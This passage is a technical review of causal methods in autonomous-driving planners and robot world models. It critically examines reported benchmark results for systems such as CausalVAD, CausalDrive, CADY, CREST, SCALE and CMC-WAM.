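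The ratio to the clean error is also an imperfect measure of dependence on speed, because a more accurate model has a smaller denominator. A better measure would be how far the fault moved each plan. The table bounds this distance, which must lie between the difference and the sum of the plan's errors before and after the fault. With the speed reading at zero, CausalVAD's plans moved by 4.3 to 5.3 metres on average and the baseline's by 6.2 to 7.7, so CausalVAD responded less. With the reading halved, the ranges are 2.3 to 3.4 metres and 3.1 to 4.5. These overlap, so the results do not show which planner depended more on speed. The same is true when the reading is 50% too high.

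Responding less to speed is not always an improvement, because speed determines when the car has to brake. A car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 40 metres from 20. A planner that ignored speed would give the same plan in both cases.

The right response to a wrong speed reading depends on what else the planner can observe. Successive camera images also show how fast the car is moving. If they contradict the reading, the planner should rely on the better evidence, or slow down if it cannot determine which is right. If nothing contradicts the reading, the plan should change, because a real change in speed would look the same. The baseline and CausalVAD both apparently use other evidence to some degree. A plan based only on a reading of 100 metres per second would put the car about 300 metres ahead after three seconds, but the errors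 at that point were 23.6 metres for the baseline and 8.2 metres for CausalVAD.

The supplement to *CausalVAD* argues that a valid causal model should become less certain or make larger errors when the speed reading contradicts the car's movement. It then presents CausalVAD's smaller errors as confirmation that the model checks its speed against the images, so larger and smaller errors could both count in the model's favour. The supplement also describes the baseline as having no ego-status inputs, which is hard to reconcile with its error increasing fivefold when the speed reading changes. The speed may reach the network by some other route, but the test is difficult to interpret without knowing that route.

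### Closed-loop results

The nuScenes tests cannot reveal the feedback that Spencer and colleagues blame, because the planner's decisions do not change what it sees next. Tang and colleagues therefore also ran tests in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator, without further training on it. CausalVAD had a driving score of 49.83 and completed 19.42 per cent of routes successfully, compared with 42.73 and 14.18 per cent for VAD-tiny. DriveMoE, a system optimised for closed-loop driving, scored 74.22 and completed 48.64 per cent.

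CausalVAD's causal structure came with a gain over its baseline, but the model still failed on four routes out of five. DriveMoE's lead over CausalVAD is more than three times as large as that gain. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CausalVAD, which was trained only on nuScenes and tested in an unfamiliar simulator.

The supplement repeats the speed corruption in closed loop:

| Speed reading | VAD-tiny driving score | CausalVAD driving score |
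|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42.73 | 49.83 |
| × 0 | 12.09 | 18.05 |
| × 0.5 | 39.21 | 45.14 |
| × 1.5 | 20.95 | 28.10 |
| 100 m/s | 2.91 | 6.49 |

Halving the speed reading lowered each planner's driving score by less than a tenth, although it had multiplied the open-loop error by about five. Raising the reading by half lowered the baseline's score by 51 per cent and CausalVAD's by 44 per cent. With a reading of 100 metres per second, where the open-loop results had favoured CausalVAD most, neither planner completed any route.

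### Are the clusters confounders?

The backdoor adjustment requires a variable that blocks the paths created by a common cause. For this variable, CausalVAD uses clusters of vectors from inside a trained network, but the clustering does not check whether a cluster corresponds to anything that influences both the scene and the driver. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) also criticises this weakness. The CausalVAD supplement justifies using ten object clusters by the ten object classes in nuScenes. If each cluster represented one class, subtracting it would remove part of the description of the object.

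The causal graph describes VAD's network more than the driving scene. Its arrow from the bird's-eye features to the object queries is correct because engineers connected them that way. A graph of the driving scene would include variables such as the weather, the traffic light and other drivers' intentions. A network can match the graph of its own architecture exactly and still rely on a spurious cue such as a brake lamp.

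Tang and colleagues treat the map as a confounder in the planning step because it influences both the other road users and the ego car's plan, but the planner already receives the map queries along with the road-user queries. Spencer and colleagues' objection to the earlier work applies here too, because a common cause that the model can observe and take into account is not a hidden confounder. There is also no reason to average over maps, as the backdoor adjustment would, because the planner needs the right action for the particular intersection where the car is.

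The subtraction gives a different result from the backdoor adjustment formula. In the earlier example of one car following another, being on a city street adds 40 percentage points to the share of moments in which the ego car slows. The ego car slows in 82 per cent of the moments when the lead car brakes, and city streets account for an average of 32 of those points. Backdoor adjustment reduces the 32 points to 20, which gives 70 per cent. Subtracting the context removes all 32, which gives 50 per cent, the share on a motorway.

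CausalVAD's derivation contains the same discrepancy. Its formula for the effect of an intervention includes the average contribution of the context, but the next step subtracts that contribution. This may do little harm in practice, because the effect of the lead car's braking is still 30 points and a later layer can add a constant back.

A more serious problem is that the network has to learn how much to subtract. In the example, the 40 points come from a table that records which road each moment belongs to. CausalVAD has no such labels and trains with the same loss as VAD, which rewards any correlation that holds in the recordings. The network computes both C and G from the query and the fixed dictionary, so the subtraction adds no information about the scene, and later layers could learn to undo much of it. Tang and colleagues freeze the dictionary so that training cannot shrink its entries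 to zero, but training could shrink the gate instead. According to the supplement, the method approximates backdoor adjustment and does not prove that the model has identified causal effects.

Like CausalVAD, *CURVE* (Liang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of contexts and refers to backdoor adjustment, but it adds the estimated context where CausalVAD subtracts it. This difference may be smaller than it looks, because CURVE's dictionary entries are learned during training and could take either sign. If so, training determines the correction, and the adjustment formula only inspired it.

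CURVE classifies whether a road scene carries a risk of collision, using a graph whose nodes are objects and whose connections are the relations between them. It estimates how uncertain each relation is and uses this to help decide which connections to remove, on the assumption that spurious relations vary more than physical ones. Liang and colleagues describe this link between uncertainty and spuriousness as heuristic. It could fail where risk assessment matters most. For example, a pedestrian half hidden behind a van is a real cause of danger, but the model could remove the connection because the scene is hard to interpret.

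### Changing what the planner learns from

In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation for causal confusion, which is that the expert's recorded path reflects driving style and small control errors as well as the road. Their planner, built on a network similar to VAD, learns mainly from the lanes and road users that its own perception system detects. It learns to choose a target lane and follow its centre, and training penalises plans that would overlap with another road user's predicted position. Where a point on the recorded path lies close enough to the lane centre, the centre replaces it as the target.

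The braking example supports part of this explanation. Its best predictor gave the lamp a weight of 0.5 because the lamp contained information about U_Y, the driver's own variation. If U_Y has variance v and the lamp's noise has variance 1, the best weight is v / (v + 1). This weight rises to 0.8 when v is 4, and falls to zero if the engineer trains the network on only the part of the braking that the hazard explains. Cleaner targets can therefore remove the predictive benefit of a spurious input without changing the network's connections.

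The replacement also discards deliberate deviations. A driver who moves slightly towards the edge of the lane to give a cyclist more room may be close enough to the centre line for the method to overwrite the manoeuvre. The planner would then have to rely on the penalty for overlapping with other road users to learn to keep its distance.

Huang and colleagues report a driving score of 78.08 and a success rate of 48.64 per cent on Bench2Drive. The success rate equals DriveMoE's, and both figures are far above CausalVAD's 49.83 and 19.42 per cent. CausalVAD was not trained for this simulator, so the gap may not be due to the methods alone. Still, the results show that a method with assumptions about lanes and collisions can perform well in closed loop without a dictionary of confounders or an adjustment formula.

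In *CausalDrive*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) state their assumptions about the road as a graph. The navigation command, the map and the ego car's present state determine a nominal path, the path the car would take if there were no other road users. The nominal path and the other road users determine what the car actually does. The structural prior is that no arrow runs from the other road users to the nominal path.

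Wei and colleagues train the first part on nominal paths computed by rule. These paths follow the lane centres along the route, at a speed based on the car's current speed, the speed limit, the traffic rules and the road's curvature. A network learns to predict these paths without access to the features that describe other road users. A second network learns the difference between the nominal path and the expert's path, and proposes several corrections for following, yielding or overtaking. A third component ranks the resulting paths.

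The separation is less strict than it appears in the graph. The part of the network that processes the camera and laser data is shared, so information about other vehicles may reach the nominal path indirectly. The correction network also learns the expert's path minus the nominal path while receiving the nominal path as an input. This is the structure covered by the November theorem, and the network could in principle relearn the whole path. Its good results suggest that this structure need not be harmful when there are plenty of recordings.

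Wei and colleagues tested the system on NAVSIM, which uses recorded scenes in which other road users do not react to the ego car. They started from DiffusionDrive, which imitates the expert's complete path:

| Version | Overall score | Time-to-collision score |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 | 94.7 |
| Nominal path only | 78.7 | 70.7 |
| With corrections | 89.9 | 95.7 |
| With corrections and ranking | 91.2 | 95.9 |

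In the second row, the car drives as if the road were empty. It stays on the road slightly more reliably than DiffusionDrive but gets dangerously close to other road users. Dividing the task in two raised the overall score by 1.8 points, and the ranking component added another 1.3.

CausalDrive's final score of 91.2 matches that of DiffusionDriveV2, which has no such causal division. On the second version of the benchmark, CausalDrive led by 89.5 to 87.5. In scenes where the expert departed far from the nominal path, such as unprotected turns and dense traffic, it led by 82.3 to 72.4. Part of this larger gap comes from a comfort measure on which DiffusionDriveV2 did very badly, but CausalDrive also scored better on staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Wei and colleagues chose these scenes by distance from their own nominal path, which may favour a planner built around that path.

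None of these tests corrupts an input, so they measure accuracy rather than stability. Their results fit the argument that causal structure leaves a model less to estimate from data. When trained on random subsets of the training data, CausalDrive did better than both versions of DiffusionDrive, and its lead over DiffusionDriveV2 narrowed as the subsets grew.

Some newer planners use a language model that can explain its decisions, but these explanations may not reveal the causal structure behind the planned path. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites results from the CausalDriveBench test. Across the driving models tested, accuracy on causal questions about a scene had no correlation with accuracy in predicting the path. A planner's explanation can therefore give a pedestrian as the reason for braking while the path depends on something else.

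## How much does causal structure help in robot control?

Causal structure is easier to test in robots than in road scenes. A robot arm's joint angles and a vehicle's speed are already separate numbers, so engineers can connect or disconnect them one by one without first extracting them from camera images. Some of the most detailed robustness tests are of CADY, a model that Murillo-González and colleagues built to predict a robot's motion.

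### How CADY works

CADY predicts a robot's next state from its present state and command. Arrows in its graph run only from the present moment to the next, as in the graph of the wheeled robot. The method estimates a probability for each possible arrow instead of choosing a single graph.

It starts with a network that has every arrow. Murillo-González and colleagues train this network on the robot's recorded motion and then apply integrated gradients, a standard technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The technique follows a straight line from an input of all zeros to the actual input x and adds up the derivatives along the way. The contribution of input i to output j is

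aᵢⱼ = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂Mⱼ(αx)/∂xᵢ dα

where M is the network and α is the position along the line. Suppose a network has learned the wheeled robot's equations exactly. At a speed of 1 metre per second and a heading of 1 radian, the robot's x position changes by 5.4 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The technique credits 8.4 centimetres to the speed, −3.0 to the heading and nothing to the turning rate.

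To turn these contributions into probabilities, the method takes the cube root of each one's size, divides it by the largest cube root and limits the result to between 0.02 and 0.98. The arrows into x′ then have probabilities of 0.98 from speed, 0.71 from heading and 0.02 from turning rate. The cube root raises the smaller contributions relative to the largest. Without it, the arrow from heading would have a probability of only 0.36.

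A second network then learns the robot's motion using masks drawn at random from these probabilities. Its first layer, the encoder, turns the state variables and commands into an equal number of internal values. For each predicted variable, a mask sets some of these values to zero. A separate small decoder network then uses the rest to compute the mean and variance of that variable's change. A planner tests many action sequences on this model, drawing a new mask at every step, and replans as new readings arrive.

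### Do the masks represent causes?

Integrated gradients measures what a network uses, which may not be what causes the outcome. In the braking example, the best predictor gave the hazard and the lamp equal weights of 0.5, but the lamp's brightness varies more, so its typical contribution is larger. The conversion would give the lamp's arrow a probability of 0.98 and the hazard's arrow about 0.83. Murillo-González and colleagues acknowledge that the technique was not designed to test causality, and call their model "causally-informed" because it borrows from causal theory without strictly following it. The brake-lamp problem is less likely in their setting, where the inputs are the robot's own state and commands.

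The masks also do not guarantee that a missing arrow means zero influence. The encoder is an ordinary linear layer, so each internal value can mix all the inputs before the mask removes anything. If the internal value meant for speed is v + 0.3ω, the turning rate ω can still affect x′ after the mask removes the value meant for ω. If the robot faces along the x axis, an error of 1 radian per second in ω moves the predicted x by 3 centimetres in one step.

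Training discourages such a mixture when it makes predictions of x′ worse. But if speed and turning rate vary together in the recordings, the mixture may barely affect the predictions, and training then discourages it no more than it would in a network without masks. Applying the masks directly to the inputs would prevent this mixing. Even then, an arrow with the minimum probability of 0.02 would appear at least once in about a third of all 20-step predictions. The zero-derivative argument therefore doesn't apply to CADY, and only experiments can show how well it keeps errors from spreading.

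### Many graphs or one?

Murillo-González and colleagues sample graphs because several may fit the data equally well. They tested the benefit on two simulated tasks: cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target. Using a single fixed graph instead lowered performance by 3.2 per cent on cartpole and 5.8 per cent on pusher, over 10 repetitions.

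A likely reason is that sampling limits the damage from a wrong graph. On cartpole, the estimated probabilities mostly matched the true graph, but the probability was too low for the arrow from the pole's angular velocity to the cart's velocity. Suppose a true cause moves an output by 1 unit per step, and its arrow has a probability of 0.3. A network trained on sampled masks can learn the full effect for the steps when the arrow is present, so its average prediction is 0.3 units. A fixed graph predicts 0 without the arrow and 1 with it. Sampling therefore does better than the wrong graph and worse than the right one. Random masks also reduce overfitting in ordinary networks, which may account for some of the gain.

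Drawing a new mask at every step can make predictions overconfident, because the robot's real causal graph does not change at random between steps. Suppose an arrow has a probability of 0.5 and, if it exists, moves the robot 1 centimetre per step. After 20 steps, it will have moved the robot either 0 or 20 centimetres. With a new mask at each step, the predictions cluster around 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of about 2.2 centimetres, so the planner gets a fairly confident prediction that is wrong in both cases. Keeping the same mask for a whole prediction would preserve both possibilities.

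### Frozen and noisy sensors

Murillo-González and colleagues compared the robustness of CADY with that of PETS, an ensemble of neural networks that also predicts a range of outcomes but has no causal masks. PETS was the strongest of six competing methods in the earlier experiments. In the frozen-sensor test, one state variable stopped updating after 10 per cent of each trial. The researchers repeated this for every state variable, with five runs each, and measured how far each model fell below its own undisturbed performance. CADY's drop in performance was 1.6 per cent smaller than that of PETS on cartpole and 6.1 per cent smaller on pusher. When they instead added random noise to the readings, in 20 trials, CADY's drop was 1.2 per cent smaller on cartpole and 13 per cent smaller on pusher.

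The gains are larger on pusher than on cartpole, which fits the theory. Pusher's state has 20 variables, compared with four for cartpole, and a model with more inputs has more irrelevant connections to remove. The cartpole gains are small, as expected in a system where most of the variables matter, but two tasks are too few to establish a trend.

CADY is also much smaller. It uses about a twentieth as many operations per prediction as PETS on pusher, and less than 1/250 as many on the Jackal, a four-wheeled ground vehicle.

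### The Jackal results

Murillo-González and colleagues drove a simulated Jackal over uneven ground while adding noise to its estimated position and heading. The second of two missions included a steep climb where the vehicle could slip. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, pooled over four planner settings with 10 runs each.

| Noise variance | Mission 1, CADY | Mission 1, PETS | Mission 2, CADY | Mission 2, PETS |
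|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 45 | 68 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 68 | 65 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 75 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 97 | 88 | 17 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 93 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 40 | 3 | 15 |
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CADY did better at every noise level on the first mission, but its biggest lead, 55 percentage points, came without any noise. That lead reflects better planning under normal conditions rather than robustness to noise. The headline figures are 85.7 against 55.7 per cent on the first mission and 27 against 2.8 per cent on the second. They come from a separate set of runs and average over the noise levels, so they combine the effects of planning and robustness.

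Relative to its noise-free performance, PETS was not clearly more fragile than CADY. Its success rate on the first mission more than doubled as the noise variance rose from 0 to 0.2. Something other than noise must have caused many of its failures, and random changes in the estimated position may have helped the planner escape places where it would otherwise have got stuck. At a variance of 0.5, CADY kept 72 per cent of its noise-free success rate and PETS 89 per cent.

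On the second mission, PETS never succeeded without noise, so the test could not show whether noise made it worse. CADY's success rate fell from 68 to 5 per cent as the variance rose to 0.2. At that variance, PETS succeeded three times and CADY twice, out of 40 runs each. At 0.5, PETS succeeded six times and CADY once. CADY's large advantage had disappeared by a variance of 0.2, but these differences are too small to show that PETS is better under heavy noise.

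In another test, the simulator ran 250 normal steps and then multiplied the speed or turning command by a factor unknown to the models. CADY's prediction error rose by 0.010 when the change affected only turning and by 0.016 when it affected speed. Turning directly affects only the heading, while speed affects both x and y, so Murillo-González and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the model limits the influence of non-causal inputs. However, an accurate model without masks could show the same pattern, because the change in speed makes the real vehicle depart from the old predictions in two variables, regardless of how the model computes them.

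The team also ran CADY on a real Jackal without further training. This shows that the model can run on a vehicle's own computer, but the team did not compare success rates with a baseline on the real robot.

### Choosing inputs by experiment

Simulators allow direct tests of whether an input matters. *Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning of Robot Manipulation* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) presents CREST, a method that first finds an action that solves one simulated scene. It then changes a single variable, such as a block's colour, and repeats the action. If the action fails, the variable is relevant. In a second round, CREST solves the changed scene while altering as few parts of the action as possible, to find which parts depend on each variable.

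One task was to stack one block on another in a scene with 10 blocks. Of the 70 variables describing the blocks, CREST kept five: two horizontal coordinates for each of the two blocks and the height of the lower one. Lee and colleagues compared a network that received all 70 inputs, one that received these five, and a partitioned one with a separate small network for each part of the action. They trained each kind 10 times in a simple simulator, using only half of the possible colours, and tested the trained networks in a more realistic simulator. They also tried each kind 10 times on a real robot.

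| Network | Solved the task without retraining, same colours | Solved the task without retraining, new colours | Real blocks stacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 inputs | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five inputs | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Five inputs, partitioned | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The two smaller networks do not receive colour as an input, so their small losses with new colours must be due to chance. Training with random colours did not teach the full network (first row) to ignore colours outside the range it had seen. On the real robot, a hand-written policy stacked all 10 blocks, so even the best learned network fell well short of what the hardware could do.

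Removing inputs and separating mechanisms had different effects on a robot's crate-opening task. CREST reduced 80 variables to six. Lee and colleagues then changed the crate's stiffness and counted the training updates each network needed to adapt.

| Network | Light crate | Normal crate | Stiff crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 inputs | 3.9 | 12.2 | 27.3 |
| Six inputs | 3.2 | 7.0 | 16.4 |
| Six inputs, partitioned | 9.1 | 14.0 | 24.0 |

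The six-input network adapted fastest every time. The partitioned network adapted more slowly than the network with all 80 inputs on the light and normal crates, and making it larger didn't help on either. This is contrary to the principle of independent mechanisms, which suggests that separate networks should be easier to update. Stiffness probably affects several parts of the opening motion at once, so a partitioned network has to learn separately the corrections that a network with shared layers can make together.

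CREST requires a usable simulator and scene variables that can be changed one at a time. In an artificial test with known answers, it found every relevant variable in all 100 trials of each kind. Noise in the actions only caused it to keep some irrelevant variables, which is safer than missing relevant ones.

### When the relevant inputs change

An input may matter in one scene and not in another, because there can be several ways to do the same task. *SCALE* (Lee, Vats and colleagues, 2023) extends CREST to learn a separate skill for each way. The method solves the task in many simulated scenes and uses CREST to find the relevant variables in each. It then groups scenes with the same relevant variables and trains one skill per group. The robot picks the skill most likely to succeed in the current scene.

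On a block-stacking task with 36 variables, SCALE found three skills with four to six inputs each. In *Causal Robot Learning for Manipulation*, Lee (2024) reports that these skills had a success rate of 90.5 per cent, compared with 86.0 per cent for a single policy using every variable and 89.9 per cent for one using the five variables CREST chose most often. The simulator's randomness can change these rates by about two points, so having several skills made no clear difference compared with the five-variable policy.

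Causal structure appeared to make a large difference when a robot had to insert a peg into a hole without seeing or feeling the hole's exact position. The peg was 1 centimetre wide and the hole 1.3 centimetres, and the estimated position of the hole had a standard error of 0.3 centimetres. The robot could locate the hole more precisely by first pressing the peg against one of four nearby walls. SCALE found one skill for each wall, with that wall's distance as the only input, and a fifth skill with no inputs. Together, the five skills succeeded in 96.5 per cent of 256 tests, compared with 62.5 per cent for a single policy with all eight inputs and 62.9 per cent for a single policy with one input.

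The single policy with one input and one of SCALE's skills were both linear, and both used the distance to the same wall. But the skill succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time on its own after training on only 25 examples, while the single policy had trained on 210. Most of those 210 examples came from scenes where the robot had used a different wall, so the distance to this wall had little to do with the right action. The improvement therefore came mainly from sorting the training data by relevant variables, and a robot with just this one skill would have done about as well as one with all five.

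### Predicting the results of actions

Newer manipulation systems often work from camera images and language instructions, where nobody has listed the variables in advance. World action models, for example, generate a robot's actions and also predict what its cameras will show afterwards. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CMC-WAM*, add causal structure to one such model, Cosmos Policy, using two equations:

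action := f_A(state, goal)

next state := f_W(state, action)

CMC-WAM keeps the original model's two billion parameters fixed and adds about 350,000 new ones. The new parameters extract some information that both equations share and some that is specific to each. Separate sets of small networks then correct the original model's actions and its predictions. At each decision, the system generates four candidate action sequences, predicts the result of each, and starts executing the one with the best predicted result.

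The second equation has no arrow from the goal to the next state, because an instruction can change the world only through the robot's actions. The network does not enforce this restriction, because both sets of corrections use features from the original model that already depend on the instruction. The network could therefore learn to predict that a cup will end up on the shelf because that was the instruction, even if the proposed action would drop the cup. Zhou and colleagues warn that what the model learns may not match the real causal mechanisms.

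CMC-WAM was tested on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated household tasks, in three runs of 1,200 episodes each. It succeeded 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 per cent for Cosmos Policy. In a further run of 1,200 episodes per system, objects were moved by 5 to 10 centimetres, some were rotated by 15 to 30 degrees, and the starting positions of doors and drawers were changed. The success rate fell to 66.7 per cent for CMC-WAM and 61.7 per cent for Cosmos Policy.

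CMC-WAM's lead grew from 2.7 to 5.0 percentage points. If the episodes were independent, the standard error of the 5-point lead would be about 2 points, so CMC-WAM is probably better from these starting positions. But the lead grew by only 2.3 points, and the standard error of that increase would be about 2.2 points, so the evidence that CMC-WAM is also more robust is weak. Using the same starting positions for both systems may make the real uncertainty smaller. The test also changed the positions of objects that the robot had to handle. Those positions are true causes of success, so the test does not show whether either system ignores irrelevant inputs.

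Choosing among four candidates accounts for part of CMC-WAM's advantage. In a single run, its success rate was 74.0 per cent with four candidates and 72.1 per cent with one. Choosing among four raised the original Cosmos Policy's success rate by only 0.1 points, which suggests that the added structure made the choice more useful. Choosing among four also raised the time per decision from 227 to 617 milliseconds.

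To check the predictions, Zhou and colleagues ran each candidate action from the same simulator state. The model ranked pairs of actions correctly in 78.8 per cent of comparisons, which is direct evidence that it can often predict which of two actions will work better. On a real two-armed robot, the system succeeded in 76 of 90 trials, but there was no other system for comparison.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAG-WAM*, instead ask what an action adds to what would have happened anyway. Their model predicts one future with the proposed action and one without it, scores both, and defines the action's gain as the difference:

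gain = score with the action − score without it

Suppose doing nothing would score 0.9 and two candidate actions would score 0.8 and 0.6. A common training method compares each action with the candidates' average, 0.7, so it encourages the first action even though doing nothing would score higher. CAG-WAM instead measures each action's gain over doing nothing. The gains here are −0.1 and −0.3, so it discourages both actions. When the robot is in use, if an action's gain is below 0.05, the model generates a second action and blends the two.

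This comparison may matter less in training than the example suggests. The score without the action is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it does not change their order. Standard policy-gradient training makes actions more or less likely according to their scores, and subtracting such a constant does not change the average update either. The subtraction can make the updates less noisy, and it affects the decision to revise an action more directly.

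CAG-WAM also scored 74.2 per cent on RoboCasa, compared with 71.5 per cent for Cosmos Policy. On LIBERO, another set of simulated manipulation tasks, it scored 99.8 per cent, compared with 98.3 per cent for Cosmos Policy. Guo and colleagues measured success under standard conditions, so these results are evidence of better performance but not of robustness to disturbances. CMC-WAM and CAG-WAM gained the same 2.7 points on RoboCasa with quite different causal designs, so it is hard to credit the gain to either design in particular.

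The gain is only as accurate as the prediction of what would happen without the action. Demonstrations mostly show robots doing something useful, so they contain few examples of what happens when a robot does nothing. Success rates don't measure whether the model predicts this case correctly. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues examined 160 benchmarks in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) and found that hardly any test counterfactual predictions like this one. Only 11 explicitly compare robots that predict the future with robots that choose actions directly.

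## Is it the structure that produces the gain?

When a structured model beats a baseline, the causal graph is rarely the only difference between them. CADY is a much smaller network than PETS. CausalDrive learns partly from rule-based nominal paths, which its base planner did not receive. Most of SCALE's success at inserting the peg came from how it sorted its training scenes. Any of these differences could produce a gain without the graph.

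Separating the explanations takes controls that change one thing at a time:

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A network of equal size without the graph | The extra parameters helped |
| The same data and training objective without the graph | Extra recordings, labels or loss terms helped |
| The full model with its extra labels shuffled | The extra training acts as a general brake on overfitting, whatever its content |
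| A wrong graph with the same number of arrows | Any sparse mask would have helped |

The wrong-graph control can make the right graph look better than it is. The wheeled robot's graph has eight of fifteen possible arrows. A random mask with eight arrows keeps only about four of the true ones on average, and the chance that it keeps all eight is 1 in 6,435. A network with such a mask lacks inputs it needs, so it will nearly always perform worse than one with the true graph. It might also perform worse than a network with no mask, so researchers need that comparison too. CADY did slightly worse with one fixed graph than with sampled graphs, but both versions used masks, so that test does not show what the masks contributed.

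### Random actions and causal masks

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) reports many of these comparisons for models that predict what happens when several agents act at once. The models were tested on three simulated tasks. In Two-Door, agents on a grid have to open a red door and then a blue one. In Navigation, two to four agents head for their goals without colliding. In Giveway, two agents meet in a narrow corridor, and one has to pull into a recess to let the other pass.

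Trained experts supplied the demonstrations, but at each step every agent took a random action with probability σ:

p(a | s) = (1 − σ) · π(a | s) + σ · ζ(a)

Here π is the expert's policy in state s, and ζ is a random choice that ignores the state and the agent's intentions. The random actions supply the variation that expert demonstrations lack. In the main experiments, σ ranged from 0.01 (almost all expert actions) to 0.99 (almost all random actions).

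A search algorithm called PCMCI+ then looked for causal links in each dataset. For every possible link from an input i to a next-step variable j, it computed a p-value, which is small when the evidence for a link is strong. Ghosh and colleagues turned the p-values into weights between 0 and 1. With their usual settings, the formula is approximately

Γᵢⱼ = 0.005 / (0.005 + pᵢⱼ)

The masked model multiplies each input by the largest of its weights. Four other kinds of model also received a graph, and a sixth, an ordinary network, received none.

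As σ rose, the recovered graphs became more accurate. The models also better predicted what happened when agents followed an adversarial policy unlike anything in the demonstrations, with error falling by up to a factor of 100 in Navigation. Across 1,240 trained models, the correlation between graph error and prediction error reached 0.59 within comparable groups. This looks like evidence that more accurate graphs improve the models' predictions.

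Two checks contradict that reading. When Ghosh and colleagues held the share of random actions (σ) fixed, the correlation fell to −0.01. They also paired each trained graph-free network with the graph that the search had found in its training data, and the correlation was 0.69, although these networks never received a graph. The share of random actions was a confounder because more random actions improved the graphs and the predictions separately.

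When the models could observe the whole state, the masked model had no significant advantage over the graph-free one across the 1,240 runs. But in Giveway and Navigation, at σ = 0.99, the masked model's error under the adversarial policy was about a tenth of the graph-free model's. The mask may therefore help when actions are almost entirely random.

The mask also imposed only weak structure. It gives each input a single weight for all outputs, so an input that affects any output stays open to all of them. In the wheeled robot, each of the five inputs affects at least one of the three outputs, so this mask would leave all five open and enforce none of the seven missing arrows. In Two-Door, it left 21 or 22 of the 29 inputs open at every value of σ. Later layers can also undo a partial reduction. A link with a p-value of 0.05 gets a weight of about 0.09, which the network can cancel by making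 the next weight eleven times larger. The result is therefore good evidence that this mask added little, but weaker evidence about masks that remove individual arrows.

### Where the mask helped

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the trained models in altered versions of the tasks. One was a stretched Two-Door room, where agents reached positions absent from the training data. When agents saw only part of the scene, the masked model's error was 53% of the graph-free model's. The mask made predictions worse when agents saw everything, apparently because it suppressed useful inputs.

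Whether the mask helped depended more on the kind of change than on its size. Rotating the room introduced as many new positions as stretching it, but the mask gave no significant benefit under rotation, because rotation swapped the meanings of the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The mask also did not help when an agent that walked into a wall reappeared on the opposite side. This changes the rule of movement, and a mask can only determine which variables a rule uses.

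The mask helped most when the states of the two doors were swapped, so that the blue one was open and the red one closed. Both models predicted the doors equally badly, but on the agents' own states the masked model had an error of 0.03 and the graph-free model 2.37. The masked model's error was thus largely contained to the doors, as the theory predicts. Since the mask acts on whole inputs, it probably worked here by weakening some door inputs for every output, similar to covering the dashboard with the black patch.

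A separate experiment on noughts and crosses tested whether it matters which arrows the graph contains. Each of the nine cells had its own small network, and a mask determined which inputs it received. A cell's next content depends only on its present content, the move and the player making it. When the training games included random moves, masks recovered from the data worked about as well as the true mask. Masks with the same number of arrows placed at random did worse in every run, and after a million training games their error was 10,000 to 100,000 times higher. Another type of network applied the mask only to its internal variables and had the same error with every mask, so a design can include a graph that doesn't affect its predictions.

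The random masks removed true causes, so their failure was predictable. A more informative test compared the true mask with no mask. In a legal game, a network can infer whose turn it is from the number of marks on the board and ignore the input that identifies the player. Ghosh and colleagues then broke the rules by letting O open the game or one player move twice. With the true mask, the networks predicted illegal moves as accurately as legal ones. Without it, their accuracy on illegal moves stayed low and fell as the share of random moves in training grew.

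The board was a misleading cue here, as the brake lamp was. Random moves in training vary which cell a player marks but never whose turn it is, so adding more of them cannot teach the network to stop inferring the player from the board. The mask removes the other cells from each cell's prediction, so the network can get the player only from the player input. This is the study's clearest example of structure providing what random actions could not.

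Random moves expose a network to more boards and to more moves on each board, and the experiment also separated these two benefits. Ghosh and colleagues built training sets with the same boards but only expert moves. Networks trained on the sets with varied moves did better in every comparison, so seeing different actions in the same situation mattered more than seeing more situations.

No mask helped when the physics changed. In a version where marks fell to the bottom of the board, every model failed, including one with the true graph of the original game.

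### How much randomness does a model need?

Ghosh and colleagues derive a limit on the error of a model trained on N samples from n agents. Apart from a fixed approximation error, it is proportional to

1 / √(N · σⁿ)

If each agent acts at random with probability σ, the probability that all n do so at the same moment is σⁿ. A model that has to predict every combination of actions needs examples of such moments. To keep the limit constant, N has to grow in proportion to σ⁻ⁿ. Compared with completely random actions, the data requirement rises by these factors:

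| Agents | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 16 |

The number of possible joint actions also grows with the number of agents. Three agents with five actions each have 125 combinations, and this count is included in the formula's constant. The proof covers systems with finitely many states and actions, so for real vehicles it suggests how the number of recordings needed grows but doesn't predict the number itself.

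A correct graph could reduce this requirement. If a car's next position depends only on its own action and that of one neighbour, a model needs varied combinations of only those two actions, however many other cars are present. With ten cars and σ = 0.5, the factor falls from 1,024 to 4. A mask must remove individual arrows from the graph to gain this advantage. The main experiments used a single weight per input, so they could not have shown it.

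More randomness is not always better, because the agents may stop visiting some relevant states, and the formula assumes that they visit them all. In Giveway at σ = 0.99, the agents behaved so erratically that their data covered only 13 per cent of the states in which they had to coordinate. Similarly, if cars steered at random, their data would contain few examples of ordinary merging. When the test agents behaved almost optimally, the best Giveway models came from σ between 0.25 and 0.5, and the error rose steeply at 0.99.

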